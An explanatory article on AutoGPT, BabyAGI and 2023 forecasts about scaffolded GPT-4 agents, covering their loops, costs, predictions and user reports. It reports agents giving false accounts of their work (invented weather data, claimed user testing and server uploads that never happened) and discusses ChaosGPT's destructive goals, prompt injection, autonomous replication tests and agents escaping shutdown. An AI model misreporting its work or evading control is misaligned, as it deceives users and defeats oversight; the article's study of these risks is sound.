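# AutoGPT and the 2023 expectation that scaffolds would turn GPT-4 into an autonomous agent

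## How AutoGPT worked, and what GPT-4 was in spring 2023

AutoGPT is an open-source program that lets a language model work towards a goal over many steps without a person typing each instruction. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the software company Significant Gravitas, published it on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023, sixteen days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the model he built it for. It drew a lot of attention within weeks, and many people expected such programs to turn GPT-4 into something close to an autonomous worker. Whether that expectation was reasonable depends partly on what the program did, which was fairly simple, and partly on what GPT-4 was like at the time.

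A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given text (the prompt), it produces more text. On its own it cannot open a file, search the web or recall an earlier conversation. Models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can read and write in one call, and anything that does not fit has no effect on the answer.

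A scaffold is an ordinary program that prompts a language model, carries out the actions the model chooses and puts the results into the next prompt. Each pass through this loop is a step. An agent is a model and a scaffold working together towards a goal over many steps. Strictly, AutoGPT is only the scaffold, though in 2023 people also used the name for the agent it formed with a model. Elicitation means getting more performance out of a trained model through prompting, tools or scaffolding, without changing its weights (the numbers set during training). AutoGPT did not change GPT-4 itself, so the hopes for AutoGPT were hopes about elicitation.

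Similar loops already existed in research. In ReAct, published in October 2022, a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023), Yang, Yue and He likened AutoGPT's running self-commentary to two other research techniques, chain-of-thought prompting and Reflexion. They described an AutoGPT-style agent as receiving only high-level goals at the start and no step-by-step guidance after that. Moving it to a new kind of task takes little more than a new goal and a description of the available tools.

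### One step of AutoGPT

The user started a run by giving the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. *AutoGPT's Prompt*, a blog post from April 2023, reproduces the full text that the program then assembled and sent to the model. The agent in this example is named Entrepreneur-GPT, and its role is to develop and run businesses. Its three goals are to increase net worth, grow a Twitter account, and "develop and manage multiple businesses autonomously".

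The prompt listed constraints below the goals. One gave the model's short-term memory as about 4,000 words, with an instruction to save important information to files. Another was "No user assistance". The prompt then listed 19 numbered commands with their arguments. The model could search Google, search a web page for the answer to a question, read, write and delete files, write tests for code, run a Python program or a shell command, and generate an image. It could also start helper agents that ran on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's cheaper and weaker model, and send them messages. Two other commands were "do_nothing" and "task_complete", which shut the program down. The list changed with the version and the user's settings. An early copy of Auto-GPT's prompt-building code includes a command for posting tweets, and it adds the shell commands only if the user has switched them on.

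Four more lines, under the heading "Performance Evaluation", told the model to review its actions, criticise itself, reflect on past decisions and finish in as few steps as possible, because "every command has a cost". The newsletter sudoapps explained the code that spring. Its writer was unsure whether these lines did anything, though repeated feedback was known to improve GPT's output in other settings.

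The prompt ended with instructions for the model to reply in JSON, a standard notation for labelled data that a program can read. One part of the reply held the model's thoughts in five fields: the thought, the reasoning, a short bulleted plan, a constructive self-criticism, and a summary for the user. The other part held one command and its arguments.

*Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023), a post on the blog of the software company Jina AI, shows the output of one step from VueGPT, an agent whose job was to build websites with the Vue JS framework. Its thought was to check for updates to the framework before starting on a to-do-list website. Its reasoning was that the newest version would have the latest features and fixes. A three-bullet plan followed, the criticism was "None", and the command was a Google search for the latest version of VueJS. It is hard to tell from examples like this how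 much the self-criticism field contributed. In one of the shopping runs that Yang and colleagues printed, the field reads "N/A", but in another it contains a sensible reason for ignoring a bad suggestion.

An early copy of Auto-GPT's main loop shows how the program handled the model's reply. It first tried to repair the JSON if the model had got it wrong, then extracted the command and displayed it. Although the prompt included the phrase "No user assistance", by default the program then waited for the user to approve each command. The user could type "y" to approve the command, "y -N" to approve the next N commands, or "n" to quit. The program passed any other input to the model as feedback, in place of a result. According to the early April README, the project's instruction page, users had to type "NEXT COMMAND" after every action.

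The alternative was continuous mode, in which the program executed every command without asking for approval. In the same README, as archived on 9 April, Auto-GPT's developers warned that this mode might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorise". A user could set a maximum number of steps. Without one, the program ran until the model issued the "task_complete" command or somebody stopped it.

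After execution, the scaffold added the result to a running list of messages. It also saved the reply, the result and any human feedback together in a long-term store. For each stored entry, it obtained an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, so that it could later look up entries by topic. Xiao thought the specialised databases that early users set up for this were overkill, because a plain search through 10,000 entries takes less than a second, while each call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds.

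The model kept nothing from one call to the next, so Auto-GPT's *chat.py* rebuilt the prompt each time. It used the last nine messages, about three steps' worth, to fetch up to ten related entries from the long-term store. It placed these entries after the fixed instructions, under the words "This reminds you of these events from your past". It then added recent messages, newest first, until it ran out of room. The prompt ended with a request to decide on the next command.

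The prompt had little room for recent history. In that copy of the code, the program kept 1,000 tokens free for the reply, and the instructions and retrieved memories could take up 2,500 more. With GPT-3.5, which had a limit of 4,000 tokens, as few as 500 might remain for the recent history, or fewer than 400 words. With GPT-4, for which the limit was set to 8,000, about 4,500 would remain. In either case, the prompt included only the agent's last few steps word for word, and the agent relied on retrieved memories or notes it had saved to files for everything earlier.

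### BabyAGI

BabyAGI, the other program people talked about that spring, came from Yohei Nakajima, a Seattle venture capitalist who described himself as an investor, not a software developer. He had seen people use ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that a friend came up with the name after Nakajima tweeted about his prototype, and that the program spread partly because its code was simpler than AutoGPT's.

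AutoGPT made one main call per step, and the plan was a few lines inside the reply, which the model wrote afresh each time. BabyAGI kept the plan outside the model, as a list of tasks, and made three calls per step with three different prompts. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, which reimplements the program with LangChain's open-source toolkit, gives all three:

- The execution prompt contains the objective, up to five related tasks from earlier steps, and the task at the top of the list. The model writes a response, which the program stores.
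- The task-creation prompt contains the objective, that result and the tasks still open. The model writes new tasks that do not overlap with the open ones.
- The prioritisation prompt contains the whole list. The model returns it in a new order, with the instruction "Do not remove any tasks".

The program then takes the new first task and repeats the process. It has no command list, and in the basic version "executing" a task means writing text about it. LangChain's guide describes BabyAGI as able to "generate and pretend to execute tasks".

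In the guide's sample run, the objective was to write that day's weather report for San Francisco, and the first task was to make a to-do list. The run stopped after three passes. In the second, the model reported that it had gathered data and gave a range of 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. In the third, it gave a range of 60 to 70, with clear skies and a current temperature of 65. It had no access to weather data and made all of this up. The list grew from one task to five and then to nine, but the run never produced a report. The guide's code does not specify GPT-4, so the run is little evidence about that model in particular, but no model could have known the day's weather without a tool. LangChain's *BabyAGI* page for JavaScript programmers also warns that without tools, the program draws up tasks but produces no concrete results.

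Press accounts could obscure the fact that Nakajima's original BabyAGI did not carry out its responses. Kahn introduced BabyAGI as a digital assistant that takes actions across the internet, and mentioned this limit only later in the article. Other developers, including LangChain's, soon added versions with tools.

### GPT-4 at the time

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The standard version had a context window of 8,192 tokens, roughly 6,000 words for prompt and reply together. A second version had a window of 32,768 tokens, but few developers could get it. AutoGPT was set up for the smaller window, and an early configuration file has limits of 8,000 tokens for GPT-4 and 4,000 for GPT-3.5. Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so an agent had to search for anything more recent.

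Access to GPT-4 was limited in spring 2023. ChatGPT subscribers could use it in a browser, but AutoGPT needed the API, the paid interface through which a program calls a model, and OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-4 API access until July. The README therefore offered a GPT-3.5-only mode for people still on the list. Even for users with access, GPT-4 did not necessarily make the decisions. In the early copy of the main loop, a programmer left a comment that the code always calls GPT-3.5 at this point, with a reminder to fix it. After OpenAI opened the GPT-4 API to paying developers generally, Auto-GPT version 0.4.4 was released with GPT-4 as the default "once again", including for choosing commands, according to its release notes. Unless the user names the model, a report on AutoGPT from spring 2023 may therefore describe GPT-3.5, even if the headline mentions GPT-4.

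GPT-4 also had no built-in way to call tools until 13 June 2023, when OpenAI added function calling. Developers could then send descriptions of functions along with the prompt, and the model, which had been given extra training for this, would return a structured request to use one. Before that, AutoGPT relied on the model following a paragraph of English instructions for replying in JSON, which is why it contained so much code for repairing replies.

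The agent also could not see images. OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4 with images at its launch, but ordinary API users could not send it any until November. AutoGPT read web pages as text, without their layout, and used GPT-3.5 for much of the summarising to save money. The model that chose the next command might therefore see only a weaker model's summary of a page.

### What a run cost

OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens for the standard GPT-4. A step that filled an 8,000-token window with 6,400 input tokens and 1,600 output tokens would cost 6.4 × $0.03 = $0.192 for the input and 1.6 × $0.06 = $0.096 for the output, or $0.288 in total. Fifty such steps would cost $14.40.

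Xiao made these assumptions on 13 April 2023. The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are less certain. Xiao said that a small task commonly took about 50 steps but gave no data, and not every step fills the context window, especially early in a run. The assumed reply is probably too long as well, since VueGPT's step comes to perhaps 200 tokens, including the JSON. The table varies these assumptions. Its last row uses GPT-3.5, which cost $0.002 per 1,000 tokens for both input and output.

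| Assumption | Tokens in | Tokens out | One step | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, full window, long reply (Xiao) | 6,400 | 1,600 | $0.288 | $14.40 |
| GPT-4, full window, short reply | 7,000 | 300 | $0.228 | $11.40 |
| GPT-4, window about half full, short reply | 3,500 | 300 | $0.123 | $6.15 |
| GPT-3.5, 4,000-token limit, short reply | 3,000 | 300 | $0.0066 | $0.33 |

Xiao's figure is best read as an upper limit for 50 steps, and a typical run of that length may have cost about half as much. AutoGPT's developers wrote in the README that a full day's work on the program could easily cost $20. That would pay for only 69 steps at Xiao's full-window price, and a day of testing presumably involved more, so the average step probably cost less. Most of the money went on input, because the scaffold resent the instructions, memories and recent history at every step.

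Even $6 was a lot for the errands people tried, such as Xiao's example of finding a recipe for Christmas dinner. A user who then wanted a Thanksgiving recipe had to pay the full amount again, because AutoGPT could not save a successful series of steps for reuse. An agent that got stuck in a loop overnight, as some users' agents did, kept running up charges the whole time. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that accidental bills from OpenAI were the most immediate risk these programs posed.

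### From release to today

According to the index Ecosyste.ms, Richards created the GitHub repository on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out. He released the program on 30 March. By 13 April it had 44,000 stars, which Xiao said it had collected in seven days, and it reached the top of GitHub's list of trending projects. A star is a bookmark, so it measures interest, and many people who starred AutoGPT probably never ran it.

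Offshoots appeared almost at once. In April the startup Reworkd launched AgentGPT, which ran a similar loop in a web browser, without installation. The same month an anonymous user set up an agent called ChaosGPT and filled in all five goal fields: wipe out the human race, take over the world, spread chaos, manipulate people into obedience and become immortal. It reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted contemptuous tweets about humankind, and newspapers covered it widely. ChaosGPT was AutoGPT with different goals, and it had the same web search and file folder as Entrepreneur-GPT.

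By mid-April people were also posting videos of agents that looked for sales leads, researched products, prepared podcasts or wrote and debugged software. AutoGPT's developers had been more modest about its original purpose in the README. They wrote that it might not do well in complex business settings, and "if it actually does, please share your results!"

Investors were still interested, and in October 2023 Significant Gravitas announced that it had raised $12 million. The repository kept gaining stars, but more slowly. Ecosyste.ms counted 166,200 on 2 September 2024, and Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* page listed 183,400 on 14 April 2026, ranking it 27th on GitHub. By then the name referred to a different product. On 20 September 2024 the developers reorganised the repository around the AutoGPT Platform, on which users assemble automated workflows from ready-made blocks,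 and moved the 2023 agent into a folder called "classic". Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI the same month.

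## What was predicted in spring 2023, and why

The people who wrote most carefully about AutoGPT in April 2023 agreed that it did not work well yet, but disagreed about how soon that would change and whether the main problem was the program or GPT-4 itself. Some of their forecasts were about useful office tools, some about artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person), and some about agents that could escape human control. Someone could, without contradiction, expect good market-research agents within a year and nothing dangerous for decades.

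### The forecasts

People on social media were very excited about AutoGPT and expected a lot from it. Christian, a blogger, collected posts from 11 and 12 April. One compared AutoGPT to giving GPT models "a memory and a body", and in another Nathan Lands wrote that such programs were improving at "a blazingly fast speed" and could soon transform business. Posts like these name no date or task, so nobody could check their predictions later.

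Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher then at OpenAI, gave the idea credibility. He called AutoGPTs the "next frontier of prompt engineering". Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* repeated the phrase and argued that agents would be the next big AI product after ChatGPT. Karpathy also compared one GPT call to one thought, and wrote that stringing calls together in loops "creates agents that can perceive, think, and act", according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 goes a little AGI with Auto-GPT*. Speaking to developers in June, he was more cautious about timing, comparing agents to self-driving cars, which are easy to imagine and demonstrate but take about a decade to turn into a product.

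Seth Herd, who approached AI from cognitive psychology and neuroscience, made the clearest prediction of a jump in capability. In the April 2023 online post *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, Herd thought it "very likely" that loops like AutoGPT and BabyAGI would "dramatically enhance the effective intelligence" of the large language model (LLM) at their core. Herd also expected that within a year the internet would be full of LLM bots thinking things up and doing them. The post opens with a warning that its author's head was spinning and that the predictions were unsure. Herd did not define effective intelligence or say how many bots would count as a full internet, so there is some room to argue about whether either prediction came true.

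Others also had short timelines, though it is not always clear how much AutoGPT influenced them. David Shapiro, who makes videos about AI and had his own agent project, thought AGI was possible within 18 months, according to the Dylan Curious Newsletter (2023). The newsletter traces his prediction to a Morgan Stanley report, so agent loops may not have been the main reason for it. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya talked about agents directly on the All-In podcast in April. According to All-In Predictions (2025), a site that compiles the hosts' forecasts, he predicted that within a year, one-person teams with agents would be able to rebuild the equivalent of major business software. His words in the transcript are less precise. He wanted to tell hundreds of such teams to "build this entire stack all over again using a bunch of agents", and thought "you'll get to that answer in less than a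 year".

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, made the most detailed forecasts that April. He said AutoGPT had so far accomplished "absolutely nothing", then softened this a little because some people reported that it was useful for market research. He expected such programs to stay severely limited in the short term, and thought improvements would not lead to a string of major accomplishments or major incidents. He thought the agents that succeeded would for a while be "less universal, less auto, and more bounded" than AutoGPT. They would mostly choose from tricks already known to work, and many would stop to ask a person for help. He also expected the AI assistants that Microsoft and Google were adding to their office software to overshadow agents for some time.

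After that, he thought it reasonable to expect "a number of large step-jumps in capability" as the various parts improved. He apologised for giving few dates, but guessed that economically important effects would start roughly when agents had good access to GPT-4.5 or something similar, or in about a year if that access took a long time to arrive. He expected agents built on GPT-5 to be much more robust, "and a lot scarier". He predicted that by the end of 2023 people would have released agents on the internet that no one could control or shut down. He also expected major problems from prompt injection, in which an agent reads a web page or email containing hidden instructions and obeys them. He expected to change his mind about a lot of this by the end of May.

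Mowshowitz's economic forecast combines two causes, scaffolds and a better model. If useful agents arrived together with a better model, he would be right, but that would be weak evidence on whether scaffolds alone could have made GPT-4 a useful agent. Herd's claim is closer to a pure claim about elicitation, because Herd expected the loop itself to raise the model's effective intelligence.

The writer Sarah Constantin was the most sceptical. In her essay *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*, also from April 2023, she accepted that a powerful AI pursuing its own goals would threaten humanity's existence and that people would probably be unable to stop it, but she denied that anyone was close to building one. She did not expect one in the 2020s and thought it unlikely in the 2030s. In her view, AutoGPT and similar programs were not agents in the sense that worried her. She later withdrew much of her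 argument in *Rethinking AI*, where she described it as scepticism that current models were on track to acquire the "special sauce" of human intelligence. Her forecast was about danger, and was compatible with a large market for agents that did routine office work.

There was also at least one numerical forecast of whether agents would soon improve themselves. On 3 May, NMorrison (2023) posted the question *Before July 1, 2023, will an agentized-LLM system improve itself?* on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probability estimates. The 226 forecasters gave "Yes" a 1% chance, and the question resolved "No". Self-improvement is much more demanding than usefulness, and the window was only two months, so someone who agreed with Herd about the coming year could also have answered 1%.

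Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, also held a two-day forecasting workshop. To find policies that would reduce existential risk from AI, the organisers wrote four scenarios for the world in 2030 and asked experienced forecasters and subject experts for probabilities. In *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*, Aldred (2023) reported in May that the participants were most optimistic about controls on exporting models and restrictions on APIs. The API restrictions would block calls that could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly uses its new abilities to improve itself further. This was a forecast about policy, not about when agents would arrive. But AutoGPT could reach GPT-4 only through the API, so the participants evidently took seriously the idea that the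 danger might come from how people called a model after its release.

### The argument for a jump

Herd and Mowshowitz gave overlapping reasons for expecting agents to improve quickly. Put together, the argument is roughly this:

- Developers had written the first programs in days.
- They had not yet tried many obvious improvements.
- Better planning and better memory should reinforce each other.
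- New ways of prompting had already produced large gains from the same models.
- So a few months of work by many people should produce much more capable agents, even without a better model.

Herd was struck by how little effort the programs had taken. BabyAGI took about three days, with GPT-4 writing all of the code, and Herd inferred that improvements might also be easier than people had assumed. This evidence is suggestive but not very strong, because the speed of the first version mainly shows how easy it is to build a loop that does something interesting. Building one that works most of the time is a different problem. Karpathy made the same point with his comparison to self-driving cars.

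Mowshowitz listed improvements that had not been tried: better memory, focus, self-reflection and plug-ins, better ways to set priorities and monitor subtasks, and better ways for people to steer an agent while it ran. None of these needed a fundamental innovation. Users complained that they had to watch for the agent getting stuck in a loop, but he thought this was easy to fix. He was less sure about its tendency to get distracted, though he thought the obvious remedies, which nobody had tried, would help at least somewhat. Herd added that it seemed easy to connect these agents to other software, including vision models, because GPT-4 could learn to use new tools from a few dozen examples.

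Mowshowitz also had a reason to expect jumps and not just steady progress. An agent like AutoGPT breaks a task into subtasks until each is small enough for the model to do directly. Once it can reliably do a larger subtask, such as finding and comparing ten suppliers, it can use that as a single step in a bigger task. A modest improvement on small subtasks could therefore make much larger tasks possible. The argument depends heavily on reliability, because if the subtasks often fail, a task that combines them is even less likely to succeed.

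The claim about planning and memory came from Herd's view that executive function (keeping track of goals and deciding what to do next), reflection and memory for past events all contribute to human intelligence, and that the loops added a crude version of each. In a follow-up later in April, Herd argued that improving either the outer script or the memory would make the other more useful.

The same month, researchers at Stanford and Google reported encouraging results from a small simulated town of 25 characters, each run by a language model. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe it, the program kept a written record of what each character observed, had the model score memories for importance and draw general conclusions from them, and used the relevant ones to plan the character's day. One character decided to run for local office and spent the day asking for votes, and by evening the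 whole town was discussing his chances. The model was GPT-3.5, so it was natural to wonder what GPT-4 could do with a similar memory. But the characters only had to behave plausibly, which leaves much more room for error than producing working software or a correct answer.

The best evidence probably came from prompting. In May, researchers published Tree of Thoughts, a method that has the model write several possible next steps, judge which look promising, and go back when a line of reasoning fails. One test was a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles with ordinary step-by-step prompting and 74% with the new method. Mowshowitz discussed the method in his newsletter *AI #13*, and wrote that there seemed to be a "gigantic overhang" of obvious, easy ideas for getting more out of current models. He found this scary, since nobody knew how many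 more there were. The result showed that a scaffold could produce a very large gain without changing the model's weights, but the gain was on a puzzle with short solutions that are easy to check, while Herd's prediction was about intelligence in general.

### Why others expected less

One reason for doubt was the lack of results. Mowshowitz noticed that despite the excitement, few people were showing off anything an agent had achieved. The positive reports were mostly about things that GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot could do anyway, though the loop perhaps saved the user some typing. He attributed this partly to the programs being new, and most users were still setting them up. In mid-April the lack of results was only weak evidence, but it would become stronger with every month it continued.

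A participant in an online discussion that spring argued that AutoGPT's failure was evidence against the whole approach, not just against one program. If GPT-4 had the raw ability to find its way around the real world, the participant reasoned, even a crude loop with some self-reflection should reveal it, and AutoGPT was more than a crude loop. The participant allowed that a subtler design might work but thought it unlikely.

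Others in the discussion disagreed. One had spent a lot of time getting ChatGPT to run long games of Dungeons & Dragons, and had found that the arrangement of prompts made a big difference. Giving the model a summary of the story so far worked much better than nothing, and continuously pruning the conversation worked better still. Another pointed out that GPT-4 cannot learn new skills from its situation beyond what fits in its context window, so the details of what the scaffold provides instead might be crucial. In other words, a model could have most of the necessary ability and still fail with a bad scaffold. Both replies seem right to me, but neither shows that a good scaffold for open-ended work was within reach.

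The Dungeons & Dragons player also doubted that adding retrieved memories to each prompt, as AutoGPT did, would help. This works well for a chatbot that answers a single question about a manual, but over many steps the wrong memories could outweigh the original instructions and make the agent more erratic. If so, planning and memory could interfere with each other, contrary to what Herd expected.

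Constantin thought that current AI systems lacked abilities that any dangerous agent would need. One was a causal model of the world, because an agent has to know what would happen if it acted, not just which things tend to occur together. Another was the ability to keep the same goal when its way of representing the world changes. Her example was a chess program trained on one format for describing the board, which generally cannot transfer what it learned to another. A person who learns that their idea of "money" or "health" was confused can usually keep pursuing roughly the same thing, but she thought nobody knew how to build a machine that did this.

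She also thought companies had little financial incentive to solve these problems, because they could make plenty of money from systems without such abilities. Mowshowitz was confident that she was wrong, since a real agent would be enormously valuable and people would keep trying to build one. He also thought that years of tinkering with scaffolds could probably get a model to pursue goals about as consistently as humans do, and that causal understanding would come as models got better at representing the world. He accepted her distinction between acting on autopilot and actually thinking. On that view, AutoGPT with a good enough model might carry out established routines without ever finding a new solution, but he pointed out that such routines fill much of most people's working day.

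### The agent overhang

Mowshowitz was glad people were building these programs, even though he took seriously the possibility that advanced AI would kill everyone. His reason was what he called an agent overhang, meaning ability already present in a model that would appear quickly once someone built the right scaffold. The overhang is the difference between what a model can do with the best existing scaffold and what it could do with the best possible one. Nobody can measure it directly, because nobody knows what the best possible scaffold is.

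A large overhang would matter for safety because a new scaffold could make a model dangerous months after it had passed its tests, without any new training run, when many people already had access to it. Training a model like GPT-4 takes a large company months and a great deal of hardware, and the company can test the model before releasing it, but anyone can write and publish a scaffold.

Mowshowitz argued that never turning language models into agents might be safest, but that this would work only if everybody held back, and they plainly would not. Someone had even told one agent, ChaosGPT, to destroy humanity. Since agents were coming anyway, he thought it was better to build them while models were weak. Agents would then become somewhat more capable with each new model, and people would see problems coming and have a chance to correct them. If developers instead waited for a far stronger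 model before putting it in a loop, very capable agents would appear suddenly.

Another commenter gave a practical reason for preferring early accidents with programs like AutoGPT. These programs depended on OpenAI's API for every decision, so OpenAI could stop a rogue agent by cutting off its access. An agent running on a model that anyone could download couldn't be stopped this way, and might copy itself while avoiding detection.

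One reader objected that Mowshowitz's evidence that people would not hold back was AutoGPT itself, and that if nobody had built it, he could equally have concluded that restraint was working. The reader also thought that restraint had not really been tested, since the AI safety community had resisted only feebly and its policy specialists did not seem to be calling for bans. This is a good objection to the claim that restraint could never have worked. It is weaker against the practical conclusion, because by mid-April the code was public and tens of thousands of people had bookmarked it. Even so, knowing that some people will build agents does not show that it is good for more people to build them.

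Treating early agents as a harmless way to use up the overhang has a further problem. Another commenter noted that for many goals, it is easy to measure whether an agent succeeded. Developers can then keep the successful runs and train the next model on them. Building agents early would then reveal what current models can do, but it would also help make later models better agents. Whether building them early is worthwhile depends on how much warning they provide and how much they speed up AI development, and nobody in the discussion had numbers for either.

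Herd thought that easily built agents were "terrible news for capabilities", but saw an advantage for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. These agents took their goals in English and reasoned in English, so people could read their plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, both philosophers, developed a similar argument in 2023 and put a number on it. They started from four probabilities by Joe Carlsmith, all conditional on somebody building AGI:

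- 0.4 that safe systems are much harder to build than comparable unsafe ones
- 0.65 that some systems then meet inputs that cause them to seek power
- 0.4 that this grows until humanity permanently loses control
- 0.95 that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe

These multiply to about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents should reduce this to about 1%, because a developer could state a goal in words instead of trying to instil it through rewards in training. The estimate covers only loss of control, so it leaves out people who deliberately give an agent a harmful goal, as ChaosGPT's creator did. It also assumes that developers would keep building advanced AI as language agents.

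### Three routes to better agents

ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, studied the same question by testing agents. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four simple agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to test how close such agents were to autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning that an agent could earn money, buy computing power, install copies of itself and change its approach when something failed. The agents completed only the easiest of 12 tasks, but the evaluators warned that this result did not put an upper limit on the risk from either model, and they named three ways future agents could do better.

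The evaluators thought it plausible that scaffolding would improve rapidly, because the techniques were public but had not yet received much research effort. Many of the agents' failures involved repeating themselves or making things up, which can depend on how a prompt presents a question. This is among the more concrete reasons anyone gave for expecting progress from scaffolds, because it is based on particular failures that a different prompt might prevent.

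Kinniment and colleagues also suspected that fine-tuning, further training that changes a model's weights, could help even if its purpose had nothing to do with replication. OpenAI had trained the released GPT-4 to be more helpful and harmless than an earlier version, and the released version completed a few more of the tasks. That training may not explain the whole difference, because the scaffold for the earlier version also had to work with a shorter context window.

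The remaining route was larger models, and the evaluators made no forecast about those. They knew of no evidence that performance on tasks like theirs improves smoothly with a model's size, so they could not rule out that the next generation would be capable of replication. But they thought it "highly unlikely" that casual users of the existing versions of GPT-4 or Claude could come close to the threshold without access to fine-tuning.

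## How runs failed: users' reports and evaluators' transcripts

In April 2023, some of AutoGPT's first users published logs and reviews of their runs. Most describe an agent that stayed busy but finished little. Later that year, ARC Evals published results and transcripts from its tests of four agents on the same 12 tasks.

### One user's log

Dan Corin (2023) described four runs in *Auto-GPT*, a post dated 23 April. He had already tried the program twice since its release. The first agent, Finance-GPT, was supposed to identify stocks and funds to buy, list the trades needed to reach a target allocation, and keep evaluating the portfolio.

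The agent began sensibly by searching Google for the state of the financial market and then for the best-performing stocks and funds. It downloaded a Forbes article, then kept trying to download it again. After several failed attempts, Corin suggested looking for mutual funds, but this made no difference.

Corin started again with the same goals. This time the agent planned to begin by analysing the current portfolio, but it chose the command "do_nothing". When Corin asked for some stocks worth investing in, it replied that it had to analyse the portfolio first, repeated its five-point plan word for word, and chose "do_nothing" again. Getting stuck was partly excusable, because the goals did not give the portfolio's contents or the target allocation. A human assistant would have asked for them, but AutoGPT's prompt included the line "No user assistance", even though Corin was there typing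 replies.

The next agent, Chef-GPT, had to choose three starters, two main courses and two desserts for a dinner party and write a shopping list. It found an article and searched it for starters that were easy to prepare and could be made in advance. The article did not answer that question, which the agent had come up with itself, and the run got no further. Corin then reduced the task to finding one simple, healthy recipe and saving it to a file. The agent found a Food Network page of quick and simple recipes, but the command for reading the page returned the answer that the text had no information on "finding a simple and healthy recipe". After several more searches of the same site, the agent recommended a Tuscan vegetable soup, with a link that did not work.

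The scaffold probably explains part of this, because the model that chose the next command received only another model call's answer to a question about the page, not the page's text. A page of links to recipes does not literally explain how to find a recipe, so a literal answer could make a useful page look useless. The dead link is harder to explain. Corin found a similar recipe at a different address on the same site, and could not tell whether the site had moved it or the model had made up the address.

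Corin called the program "a cool toy" that could do a lot but not really accomplish much. The only ways Corin knew to debug it were to try new prompts and give it more feedback.

### Reviewers' tests

Avram Piltch tried AutoGPT and BabyAGI for Tom's Hardware the same month and found no practical use for which either did a good job. In his most successful run, AutoGPT took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps to write a three-page website for a web design company he had invented. Piltch had told it that the company did not collect any user data, but the privacy policy listed the kinds of personal data the company might collect. The home page advertised a team of experienced developers that did not exist. Piltch admitted that he had given the agent very few facts, and that a human designer would have asked him for more.

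In another run, the agent drafted a Windows tutorial and then said it needed to test it on a sample group of users. Piltch approved the step, curious how it would do this. About ten seconds later, the agent reported that it had refined the tutorial based on the feedback, though the text had barely changed. Similarly, when working on the website, the agent wrote about uploading the files to a server, although Piltch had given it no login details and knew of no command for doing so. Its next thought was about "our successes" with the transfer. False reports like these can do more damage than a loop because they go into the agent's history, and later steps may rely on them.

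BabyAGI had trouble keeping to its own task list. When Piltch asked for five Windows tutorials, it listed five topics and wrote the first tutorial. It then changed the whole list and started again from the top, sometimes with a topic it had already covered, repeating this until he stopped it. BabyAGI's design helps explain this, since the plan survives only if the model reproduces the list faithfully every time it reorders the tasks.

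The reviewer for New Atlas also saw impressive plans followed by loops. Piltch expected the agents to improve as language models improved, since the agents only chained together the models' answers. He also expected them to become more useful quickly because both projects were in very active development, so his review supports both sides of the argument about scaffolds and models.

### What people found useful, and what their reports leave out

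Market research was the use people mentioned most often. Mowshowitz (2023), in *On AutoGPT*, passed on reports that the program was good at this and faster than using GPT-4 or Bing directly. An Ars Technica article from 14 April, reposted in Creative Collaboration's *Hype grows over “autonomous” AI agents that loop GPT-4 outputs* (2023), gave the example of an agent that researched the market for waterproof shoes, and raised the risk that such an agent might invent the reviews it relied on. Such research suits an unreliable agent fairly well, because half a report can still be useful. But errors are hard to notice, since a made-up review looks much like a real one, whereas a program with a serious bug usually fails to run.

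Some users had better experiences. *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, published in The New Atlantis in summer 2023, describes a search for French restaurants in which Google gave poor results. AutoGPT rewrote the code it was using, switched to another search engine with new queries, and ran the program again. The writer saw this as the main advance over ChatGPT, where a person has to redirect the search after every dead end. Corin's agents never changed approach in this way, so the ability seems to have worked only some of the time.

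Other success stories came from people with something to sell. In late April Joshua Browder, the head of DoNotPay, a company that automates consumer complaints, said he had given AutoGPT access to his bank, financial statements and email. AutoGPT reportedly got a $100 credit and 20% off from the cable company Comcast by negotiating over live chat, and started a dozen other disputes that were still unresolved. New Atlas' *The insane promise* disputed that AutoGPT could do this by itself, and suggested that DoNotPay's own app had probably done most of the work.

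These people all chose their own tasks and decided what counted as success, so it is hard to combine their reports into a success rate. Anyone who asked for a continuously managed portfolio wanted something AutoGPT had no tools to provide. At the other extreme, one user asked it "What is life?", and Digital Trends included the run in a list of amazing things people had done with the program. The run took about an hour, cost about a dollar, and processed some 660,000 characters of articles. The answer was apparently good, but it is hard to say what would have counted as a failure.

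That user had run the program on GPT-3.5 because he had no access to GPT-4 yet, and Mowshowitz was in the same position. Corin does not say which model he used. Some of the failures people blamed on AutoGPT in April may therefore have been due to the weaker model, but some of the successes may also have come from runs on that model.

It is also unclear whether the people who published reports were typical users. One enthusiast who followed the project that spring thought the vast majority of users were getting stuck on technical problems, and that those who could solve them got little out of the program anyway. The same person had watched it for hours like a television show and enjoyed seeing it go wrong. Lifehacker reported that the AI researcher Jim Fan regarded AutoGPT as a fun experiment, and many users probably treated it as one.

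### The ARC Evals experiment

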